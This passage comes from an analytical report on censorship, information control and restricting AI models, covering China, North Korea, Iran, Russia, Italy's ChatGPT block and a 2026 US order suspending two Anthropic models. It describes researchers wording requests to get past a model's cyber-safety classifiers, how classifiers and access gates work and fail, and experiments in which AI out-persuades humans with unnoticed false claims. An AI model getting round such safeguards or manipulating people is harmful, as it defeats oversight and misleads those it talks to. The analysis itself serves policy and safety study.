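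On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government departed from this approach and suddenly blocked Instagram, the photo-sharing service. In a sample of posts tagged with places in mainland China, the number of people using Instagram fell from about 6,400 a day to about 3,400. The 53 per cent who carried on could do so only with a tool such as a VPN. One VPN app jumped overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

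The new VPN users also went to blocked sites other than Instagram. Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, gained new users from the mainland at more than six times its usual rate. Most of these new Twitter users followed entertainers and athletes, and few mentioned politics on their first day. Within days they were writing about the protests in Hong Kong roughly as often as users who had joined earlier. Readers of Chinese-language Wikipedia also turned to blocked pages on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, although the page-view counts include readers outside China.

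Unlike the ban in the *Spycatcher* affair, which made people want the banned book, the block did not raise interest in Instagram. People wanted to keep using it as they had before, and the VPN they needed for that also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship, points out that these users could have used a VPN earlier but downloaded one only after the block.

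A VPN opens every blocked site at once, so each popular service that a government blocks gives people more reason to get one. They will do so when all the blocked sites together are worth more to them than the VPN's price and the trouble of using it. Suppose the price and trouble are equivalent to 5 dollars a month for a user who values blocked news at 1 dollar. She won't get a VPN for the news alone. If the government then blocks a photo service that she values at 6 dollars, she will get one, and she can then read the news at no extra cost.

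If a government slows a foreign photo service a little every month instead of banning it outright, a user may move to a domestic rival before she is annoyed enough to look for a VPN. She may not notice the interference, because a slow page looks like a poor connection. China seems to have done this with Google, slowing it for years before blocking it completely in 2014. Gradual slowing can therefore keep more people off a service than a sudden ban would, if they have a substitute and only mildly prefer the original.

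Friction has two weaknesses. First, demand can change. Chen and Yang created a lasting habit with quizzes that paid each student at most 10 dollars, and *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) shows that a crisis can do the same. Second, friction deters everyone except the determined, so it only helps against harms that grow with average exposure.

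### North Korea

North Korea relies far more on fear of punishment than on making information harder to reach. Almost nobody there can use the global internet, and the state fixes radios and televisions so that they receive only its own channels. Smugglers bring in foreign films and dramas from China on discs, USB sticks and memory cards. Government-approved phones cannot open files that lack an official digital signature, and some take screenshots at intervals so that inspectors can see what the owner has been watching.

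A North Korean law of December 2020 provides for long terms of forced labour for people who watch South Korean films or listen to South Korean music, and permits the death penalty for those who distribute them on a large scale. People who have left the country describe officers who took bribes to overlook a film. Severe penalties make being caught worse, which also lets officers demand larger bribes.

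Nobody can run an independent survey inside the country, so researchers ask people who have left. Large majorities of recent leavers say they watched foreign films or dramas while living there. But most come from provinces on the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to get. Most are also women, some of whom traded in the markets where such goods circulate.

The films may also have been one reason they left. If 30 per cent of North Koreans watched foreign films, and viewers were five times as likely to leave as non-viewers, then 68 per cent of those who left would be viewers. These figures are invented, but the direction of the bias is plausible, since the students in Beijing also became more likely to plan to leave after they read foreign news.

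The sample has also shrunk. More than 1,000 North Koreans reached the South in 2019 but only 63 in 2021, after North Korea sealed its border during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of what outsiders know therefore describes the years before the harsher law of 2020. The surveys show that outside information got past the controls despite severe penalties, but not what share of the population it reached or whether the 2020 law has reduced that share.

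Comparing people of the same age and from the same province who left in different years would be more informative than the overall percentage. If smuggling had become harder, the share who had recently seen foreign material should fall from one year's leavers to the next. Even this comparison would be unreliable if the new controls also changed who was able to leave.

### Permitted-site lists in Iran and Russia

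China's filter blocks the sites on a list, so a new site stays open until a censor notices it. A government can instead block every site by default, including new ones, until somebody approves them. Iran and Russia have both moved in this direction.

Iran has built a national network meant to keep banks, messaging services and government offices running without the global internet. In June 2025, during its 12-day war with Israel, the government cut almost all outside connections for several days, saying it was guarding against cyberattacks. It imposed another near-total shutdown in January 2026 during nationwide protests. A government that can disconnect its country during a war can also do so during protests. Some Iranians still got online with smuggled satellite terminals, which bypass the national network.

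In 2025, the Russian authorities began switching off mobile internet in one region after another, saying this would stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by the mobile network. The shutdowns cut people off from foreign websites and also from the services they used to pay in shops, order taxis and find their way. In September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of services that were to keep working during shutdowns. It included the government's services portal, the search company Yandex, the social network VK, large online shops and Max, a messaging app that the government promotes.

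The list makes a shutdown less painful, and so easier to repeat or prolong. It also favours the firms on it, which have less reason to object to a shutdown because they can take customers from firms whose sites don't work. Small and new firms lose most, because officials are unlikely to have heard of them.

The losses from an internet shutdown are hard to estimate. A common method multiplies the daily output of a country's online businesses by the number of days offline. This overstates the loss when people only postpone purchases until the connection returns, and understates it when a programmer emigrates or a foreign customer looks for a more reliable supplier. It also leaves out the harm to someone who could not call a doctor.

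A permitted list is harder to bypass than an ordinary filter, but anyone who can rent a server from a permitted hosting company may be able to relay traffic through it. A permitted service can also include AI. Yandex, for example, has its own AI assistant. A list like Russia's can therefore block foreign chatbots but leave people using a domestic one, which doesn't address dependence on AI and may give the state more influence over the answers.

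### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and opened an investigation into OpenAI. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It acted to protect privacy and did not claim that Italians would be safer without AI. Other AI tools remained available, including the chatbots Claude and Bard and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology. People could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, and guides to doing so soon appeared online.

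The sudden block let economists measure what people lose when a government takes a chatbot away. They studied programmers because GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, keeps a public record of much of their work. To separate the block's effect from that of other events that week, they compared the change in output in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days. If output fell by 5 per cent in Italy and 3 per cent in France, for instance, they would attribute a fall of 2 percentage points to the block.

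Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined more than 8,000 programmers and reported that output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. The fall was in software releases (finished versions for others to download), and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these programmers published a release on an average day, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not change measurably, nor did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

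A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It no longer found the large fall. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose.

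ChatGPT made many mistakes in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. A beginner who cannot recognise a bad answer may lose more time fixing it than they saved by asking.

A third estimate differs from both. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the block. The three results cover different people and use different measures of output, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but quoting only one of them is misleading. The 2024 paper also compares just four working days before the block with four after it, because Easter followed. A period that short can show disruption, but not what happens when people learn to work without a tool or when a country falls behind its competitors over several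 years.

Some programmers kept using ChatGPT, which further complicates the estimates. *Beyond Code* reports that Google searches for VPNs rose in Italy during the block and returned to normal afterwards. But searches indicate interest rather than use, and these came from all Italians, not only programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of bypass tools, though their later paper calls the evidence tentative. If a third of the programmers had carried on as before, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean that those who lost access produced about 13 per cent less.

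A government cannot use these numbers to estimate how much harm a similar block would do now. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, it made errors that later systems avoid, and few firms had built their work around it, so losing it for a few weeks was more an inconvenience than a serious loss of labor.

The block ended in late April 2023, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's privacy concerns. People could get around it from the beginning, but it still put pressure on a company that wanted Italian customers. A government can bargain in this way only with someone who can change the product and wants to return to the country's market. Bargaining would not have worked for an open-weight model that Italians had already downloaded.

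## Keeping dangerous knowledge and AI models with their holders

Nobody can bargain over a technology that has already spread, so some governments and companies try to keep the most dangerous ones from spreading. How long they can do this depends on how soon outsiders could make the technology themselves.

### Rediscovering a secret

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment to learn how much protection secrecy gave. It tested whether a few capable people could design a nuclear weapon without any secret information, and called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever unknown country would build a bomb next. Three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience took part, two at a time. They could use any published literature. When they wanted to run an experiment,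 they described it, and the laboratory's experts worked out what the result would have been.

The physicists had a design after about two and a half years. Officials still keep much of the laboratory's report secret, but the physicists later recalled being told that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Twenty years after the first bombs, then, secrecy about the design would have delayed a small team by a few years at most.

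The experiment showed that outsiders could rediscover a weapon's design, but not that they could manufacture it. The physicists never had to build anything, and the experiment assumed that a country could obtain the nuclear material, which is usually the hardest part. The people who supplied the imaginary results were also weapons experts.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who relied on judgement that nobody had written down and that new staff learned over years of working beside experienced colleagues. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies in the American bomb project, and Britain had sent scientists to work on it, yet each still needed years to build its own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without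 training successors, some of the skill would be lost and a later generation would have to reinvent it. That would probably be easier than inventing it the first time, since everyone would know that a bomb can work.

The Livermore physicists rediscovered the part of bomb-making knowledge that people can write down. Unwritten skill matters more in building a reliable weapon. A government that wants to deny others a bomb therefore gains more from guarding nuclear material and experienced people than from guarding the basic idea.

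Unwritten skill protects AI models less than it protects dangerous knowledge. Engineers need a great deal of it to train a leading model but much less to run one, so a thief who copies the trained weights can use the model without knowing how to train one.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Madison, Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in the virus health officials should watch for. Critics feared that publishing the methods would help someone start a pandemic.

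In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already made the idea public by describing his results at a conference that September, so the board could only try to contain the data.

Under the board's plan, scientists and health officials with a good reason would still have received the full details. Nobody had a system for choosing these people or sending them the details securely, and governments failed to build one in time. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board read revised versions in March and reversed its position to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for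 Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to Science, and granted it in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

The dispute therefore delayed publication of the details by about half a year. Researchers also voluntarily paused such experiments from January 2012 to January 2013, which gave governments time to write rules for them. But the dispute drew worldwide attention to two papers that few people outside the field would otherwise have read. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but an attempt could have failed or stayed secret, so this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

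### The order to keep foreigners away from two AI models

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its strongest models to defend their software. Mythos 5 is a different model from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also withheld from the public earlier in the year.

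Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so Anthropic relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request looks like preparation for a cyberattack.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told American officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had worded their requests so that the model identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

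Accounts of Friday 12 June differ in part. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An anonymous source at Anthropic said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further explanation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline would have passed. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

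The order barred every foreign national from using the models anywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It did not require Anthropic to shut the models down, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official told Axios that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

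In his letter, Lutnick explained that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters saw a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

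Other experts doubted that the law applied. Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border or that someone in the United States gives to a foreigner. But Anthropic's weights had stayed where they were, and customers abroad had only sent questions to its servers and received answers. These experts told Reuters that the export rules do not control such remote access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that officials and companies now struggle to say what counts as an export.

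Anthropic and the US government had also clashed earlier in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The dispute made it harder for outsiders to trust the government's stated reason for the order, though it does not prove that the order was a punishment.

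### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It reports that several models could find the same flaws. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model anyone can download. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model. If this is right, the order denied foreign intelligence services an ability they could already have had for free.

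Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

The government's worry could still have been reasonable, because a bypass that exposes something harmless might be a first step towards one that exposes everything. A US official said the government ran its own tests once officials realised they had to address the problem. An administration official also told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had passed the level that Mythos set. The two sides disagreed about whether this bypass gave access to abilities at that level.

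They had no agreed way to settle this. Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first measure, since a free model can do the same thing. But companies would be scoring their own products, so a government would need to be able to repeat the tests.

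### What happened to the allies

The order treated Britain the same way as Russia. Anthropic already tried to block users in hostile countries, according to Axios, so one of the order's main new effects was to shut out legitimate users in allied countries, including security staff. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries, including healthcare, power and water providers, use Mythos to scan their own systems, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

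The British government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. It also reports that British hospitals, banks and government researchers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. Few of them can have depended on it heavily, because it had been public for only three days. The same order a year after release would have done far more damage.

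At the G7 summit in France the following week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats said these might be countries or companies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008 and warned about essential services depending on a single provider. Tom's Hardware reported that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to the best models "critical infrastructure" and said they needed more control over it.

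Those reactions point to a harm that outlasts the order. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the ban gave ministers a new reason to spend it. If allies respond by training their own powerful models, more companies will hold dangerous weights, and the American government will have authority over a smaller share of them.

### How the order was lifted

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. The company thought it had already fixed the problem. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, disagreed and asked for more changes, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

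On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access, many of them among America's largest firms (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The government did not explain how it chose them. On the same day OpenAI said it had postponed the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and would offer it only to vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers" (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

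Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models altogether, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This ended the legal ban on foreigners using them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5, the stronger model, was still available mainly to Americans. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign Glasswing partners, and Axios wrote on 3 July that nobody knew when or how allies would get the models.

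Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own count, blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can usually help with routine work. The order closed one known gap, but it also left all customers without Fable 5 for about three weeks.

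### Three kinds of gate

The June order sorted users by nationality, and Project Glasswing sorts them by organisation. Fable 5 is open to anyone but sorts requests, refusing dangerous tasks. OpenAI chose the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI plans to offer looser restrictions through a separate programme called Daybreak.

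| Gate | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it leaves undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality: the June 2026 order | Foreigners who cannot pass as Americans | American criminals; foreign agents who use an American's account | Hospitals, banks and utilities in allied countries; foreign staff at American firms |
| Vetted organisation: Project Glasswing | Almost everyone with no known employer or purpose | Dishonest employees; intruders in a partner's network | Small organisations that nobody has vetted |
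| Capability: Fable 5 and the public version of GPT-6 Astra | Most requests for help with an attack | Users who find a bypass | Defenders whose requests look like attacks |

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. About 96 per cent of the world's people are not American, and the order excluded all of them to stop a few intelligence services, which are among the users best able to pose as Americans. The best argument for the order is that American courts can punish an American who misuses a model but usually cannot punish a Russian officer who does the same. But a company could get much of that benefit by requiring proof of identity from everybody.

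A nationality rule is also hard to apply to software. Many firms build a model into products that send it questions automatically. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a firm could break the rule if a foreign contractor used such a product, even indirectly. An American bank would need to know the nationality of everyone whose request might reach the model.

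Vetting each organisation matches the danger better, because it checks what the organisation intends to do and whether it can protect its account. But the risk of misuse rises as more organisations get access. If each of 100 partners had an independent 2 per cent chance each year that an intruder or a dishonest employee would misuse its access, the chance of this happening to at least one of them in a given year would be 87 per cent. Such misuse is less serious than a leak of the model's weights, since the company still runs the model and can close the account. However, the company has to notice the misuse first, and an attacker may do a lot of harm in a few days.

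The partners help people outside the programme when they repair software that those people also use. When a large firm fixes a flaw in a common web browser, a village clinic gets the repair with its next update. But the clinic gets no such help with an old program that only it and a dozen others still run. A repair may even leave the clinic worse off for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack those who haven't installed it.

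Whoever vets firms for access also has power over the market, because a firm with the best model can protect itself and its customers better than a rival without it. If officials choose the firms and keep their criteria secret, companies will try to please the officials. One person told Axios that the June order had in effect created a licensing system, because no company would now risk a quarrel with the White House. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would reduce this problem, but attackers could use the published criteria to learn what to fake.

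A gate based on capability leaves the fewest people without any access, and it is the most attractive option for most uses. It is difficult to apply because finding a flaw to fix it looks almost the same as finding one to exploit it. Anthropic set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still reaches nothing dangerous.

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks more innocent requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical set of a million requests about computer security, 100 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 innocent ones, or roughly 500 innocent requests for each malicious one. Most of the people refused would be programmers and defenders.

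The one malicious request that gets through also matters, because its author may have been trying all day. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker will more likely than not succeed within 70 attempts. The company therefore has to notice people who keep rewording a forbidden request. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, which is a drawback for customers who do confidential work.

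Anthropic doubts that any company can make a model immune to such bypasses. It distinguishes a narrow bypass, which exposes one behaviour, from a universal one, which gives access to a whole class of dangerous abilities. By the end of June nobody had reported a universal bypass for Fable 5, though Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal bypasses eventually.

These access controls work best together. Anthropic and OpenAI now release their strongest models this way, with a public version that refuses dangerous tasks and a less restricted one for vetted defenders. In July, that arrangement mainly lacked a way for allied defenders to get access. The bird flu dispute had a similar gap, since everyone agreed that some scientists should see the details but no one could say how to arrange it. None of these controls helps if a thief copies the model's weights.

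### How much time the gates buy

Guarding a model keeps its capabilities from others only until somebody releases an equally capable model for download. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both estimates fall within the 3 to 12 months that Bengio and colleagues gave for common benchmarks.

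These figures are rough. A developer can tune a model to do well on tests, and then the real gap is longer than it looks. Companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, which gives them and their early partners a longer lead. But a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers (a method called distillation), so selling public access may help shorten the gap. Chinese developers also made significant progress during the summer of 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate.

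Even a delay of four to seven months can be useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems with the restricted model. Suppose they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, a rate made up for illustration. If attackers got a comparable model after four months, 40 per cent of the flaws would still be open, and after seven months, 20 per cent. Organisations that run outdated software for years, as many power and water companies do, would fix far fewer.

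Only defenders with the restricted model get the head start. If open-weight models catch up after *L* days, defenders who wait *a* days for access have *L* − *a* days to prepare. The June order stopped work for about 18 days, which used up 15 per cent of the head start if the lag is four months (122 days). At the same repair rate, 45 per cent of flaws would still be open when a comparable open-weight model arrived, instead of 40 per cent.

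A British water company that never gets access to the model has no head start. It is safer during those months because many attackers also lack the model, but its flaws are still unrepaired when they end. Denying a model to allies as well as enemies therefore mostly delays the danger to the allies.

The delay formula used earlier for smuggling and disease would overstate the delay a gate can provide here, because another company trains the open-weight model independently, much as the Livermore physicists worked out their design from published papers. Even a gate that never leaks provides no more than the four to seven months of delay. For the skill in Amazon's report, the delay may already have been zero, since Kimi K2.7 had that skill too. This limit is one reason some people want worldwide restraint on training.

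Governments might lengthen the lag by denying rivals the chips they need for training, since chips are harder to reproduce than ideas. They might also persuade open-weight developers to stop releasing their best models. China is now considering a similar measure for its own reasons.

### China's proposed export controls

Chinese companies supply many of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 officials in Beijing met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the officials more anxious to protect China's own.

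By October the talks had led to a draft in which the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not freely export, including large models, AI agents for defence and other sensitive uses, chip designs and computing clusters. The controls would also cover the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), these are models trained on "important data" that either have at least two trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's ten best. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 meets the size threshold.

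*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists a further threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and presents the use of important data as a separate reason for control. The difference matters because "important data" means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and a company might be able to train a large model without using any. The public can comment until 15 November 2026, and the final text may resolve the difference.

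China's draft is almost the reverse of the American order. The Commerce Department stopped foreigners from sending questions to a model whose weights never left the company. China would let foreigners keep using its models through websites, apps and other online services, but would control the transfer of the weights, a step that nobody can undo.

But the draft makes a large exception for open-source technology and research that is already public, and companies that export open-source AI could get licences automatically. If officials apply the exception generously, Moonshot AI could keep publishing its weights, and the controls would do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. If officials are strict, the best Chinese models would stop being available for download, and the lag between open and closed models would probably grow.

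The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent criminals and other non-state groups from using AI to attack essential infrastructure. The draft could equally be meant to protect an industry. It covers solar panel production and gene therapies, in which China also leads or is catching up. The consultant Ryan Etzcorn told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not stand still while relations with the West improved. China added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the American government threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US business.

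Strict controls would do the most harm to people who chose open weights to avoid depending on a foreign company. Shivam points out that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models already face uncertainty about future releases. A small community that runs a Chinese model on its own computers could keep its copy, but it might never receive a better one. Its AI would then fall further behind the systems that outsiders could use against it.

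## Why contact between communities that use AI may become riskier

Outsiders with better AI could break into a community's computers or persuade its members. Strangers have always tried to persuade people, and many communities have survived it, partly because a missionary or salesman can hold only so many conversations in a day. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects AI to remove that limit. In *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), he also expects AI to give communities a far better way to keep outsiders away. He fears that some will use it and never open up again, though he isn't confident that this will happen.

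### How an enclave could close for good

Shlegeris wants to know what could still go wrong if the world avoided the better-known disasters, so he assumes that four problems don't arise.

- AI systems don't take over. They broadly do what people want.
- No person or company uses AI to seize power, which stays spread among people roughly as it is now.
- AI may do most of the work, but governments share out the proceeds, so nobody needs a job to live decently.
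- Governments don't decide centrally how far AI may help people protect their beliefs from outside influence. They muddle through with something like today's norms, which in the United States leave parents fairly free to teach their children at home.

He then argues that contact with the outside world will become more dangerous. Companies have already made the internet more addictive by optimising it to hold people's attention, and AI could do this much better. Social movements could try out provocative messages as fast as AI can write them and keep whichever ones spread. Small movements could also keep their members more easily, because they would no longer lack talented writers and film-makers.

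AI would make skilled manipulation cheap enough to use on everybody. Very rich people already have to deal with clever strangers who study them to get their money. Suppose a skilled swindler spends a month on each target, that month costs $10,000, and the scheme works on 1 target in 100. It is profitable only against people who would lose more than $1 million. If an AI system did the same work for $10 at the same success rate, the scheme would be profitable against anyone who would lose more than $1,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a farmer might start to need the protection that only a millionaire needs today. Shlegeris thinks parents who wanted to shield their children from such a world would be right to be scared.

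Meanwhile, isolation would get easier. A church that wants to keep its children away from mainstream culture now has to review every book and film, find other teaching materials and watch the children's friendships. AI could write thousands of novels that share the church's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It could teach calculus superbly without ever mentioning evolution, and it could read every message a child receives. Isolation would also have fewer disadvantages. Children from closed communities often struggle to find good jobs because they lack qualifications and contacts, but this would matter much less if nobody had to work.

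Closed communities change partly because old leaders die and younger people have seen something of the world. If medicine could stop ageing, the elders who set the rules in 2025 could still enforce them in 3025. Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI system how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The system answers that the congregation will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and supplies filters, lessons and monitoring for that purpose. Some members follow the advice and keep their faith for a very long time.

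The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody inside or outside a community can correct its beliefs or rules any longer. The argument depends on every one of its steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### How well AI already persuades

An earlier essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, also warned that fear of manipulation by other people's AI could split society into isolated ideological groups. But it gave good reasons to doubt that people are easy to persuade. Easily manipulated people would have done badly in the past, so evolution has probably made us hard to fool in short encounters with strangers. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

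The essay suggested that persuasion is limited mainly by how much time the persuader has with someone. A charismatic spouse influences people far more than an advertisement does, and an AI companion could talk to someone as often as a spouse does. The essay estimated a 30 per cent chance of AI companions as influential as a charismatic spouse, and a 15 per cent chance of AI that could win the trust of a stranger who had been warned about it. Both estimates were for a period well before AI could plan strategically over months, and the essay called them "very made-up numbers".

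In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

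The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. They could win bonuses of £1,000. AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did, and no individual human did better than the AI.

| Persuader | Average message | Average delay | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
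| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. They still lost to it, but they tied with an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins by giving more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. But the restrictions changed the length and pace of the AI's messages as well as the number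 of claims, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A community therefore can't count on its members to notice when an outside AI misleads them.

Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, they and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence. The June 2026 version of the paper put the gap at 10.8 pence, as Clark reported at the time in *Import AI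 462*, so it is less certain how much more the AI raised than that it raised more.

### What the experiments say about a closed community

Most of the effect had worn off when the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A single conversation with a stranger's AI is therefore unlikely to make someone leave their church.

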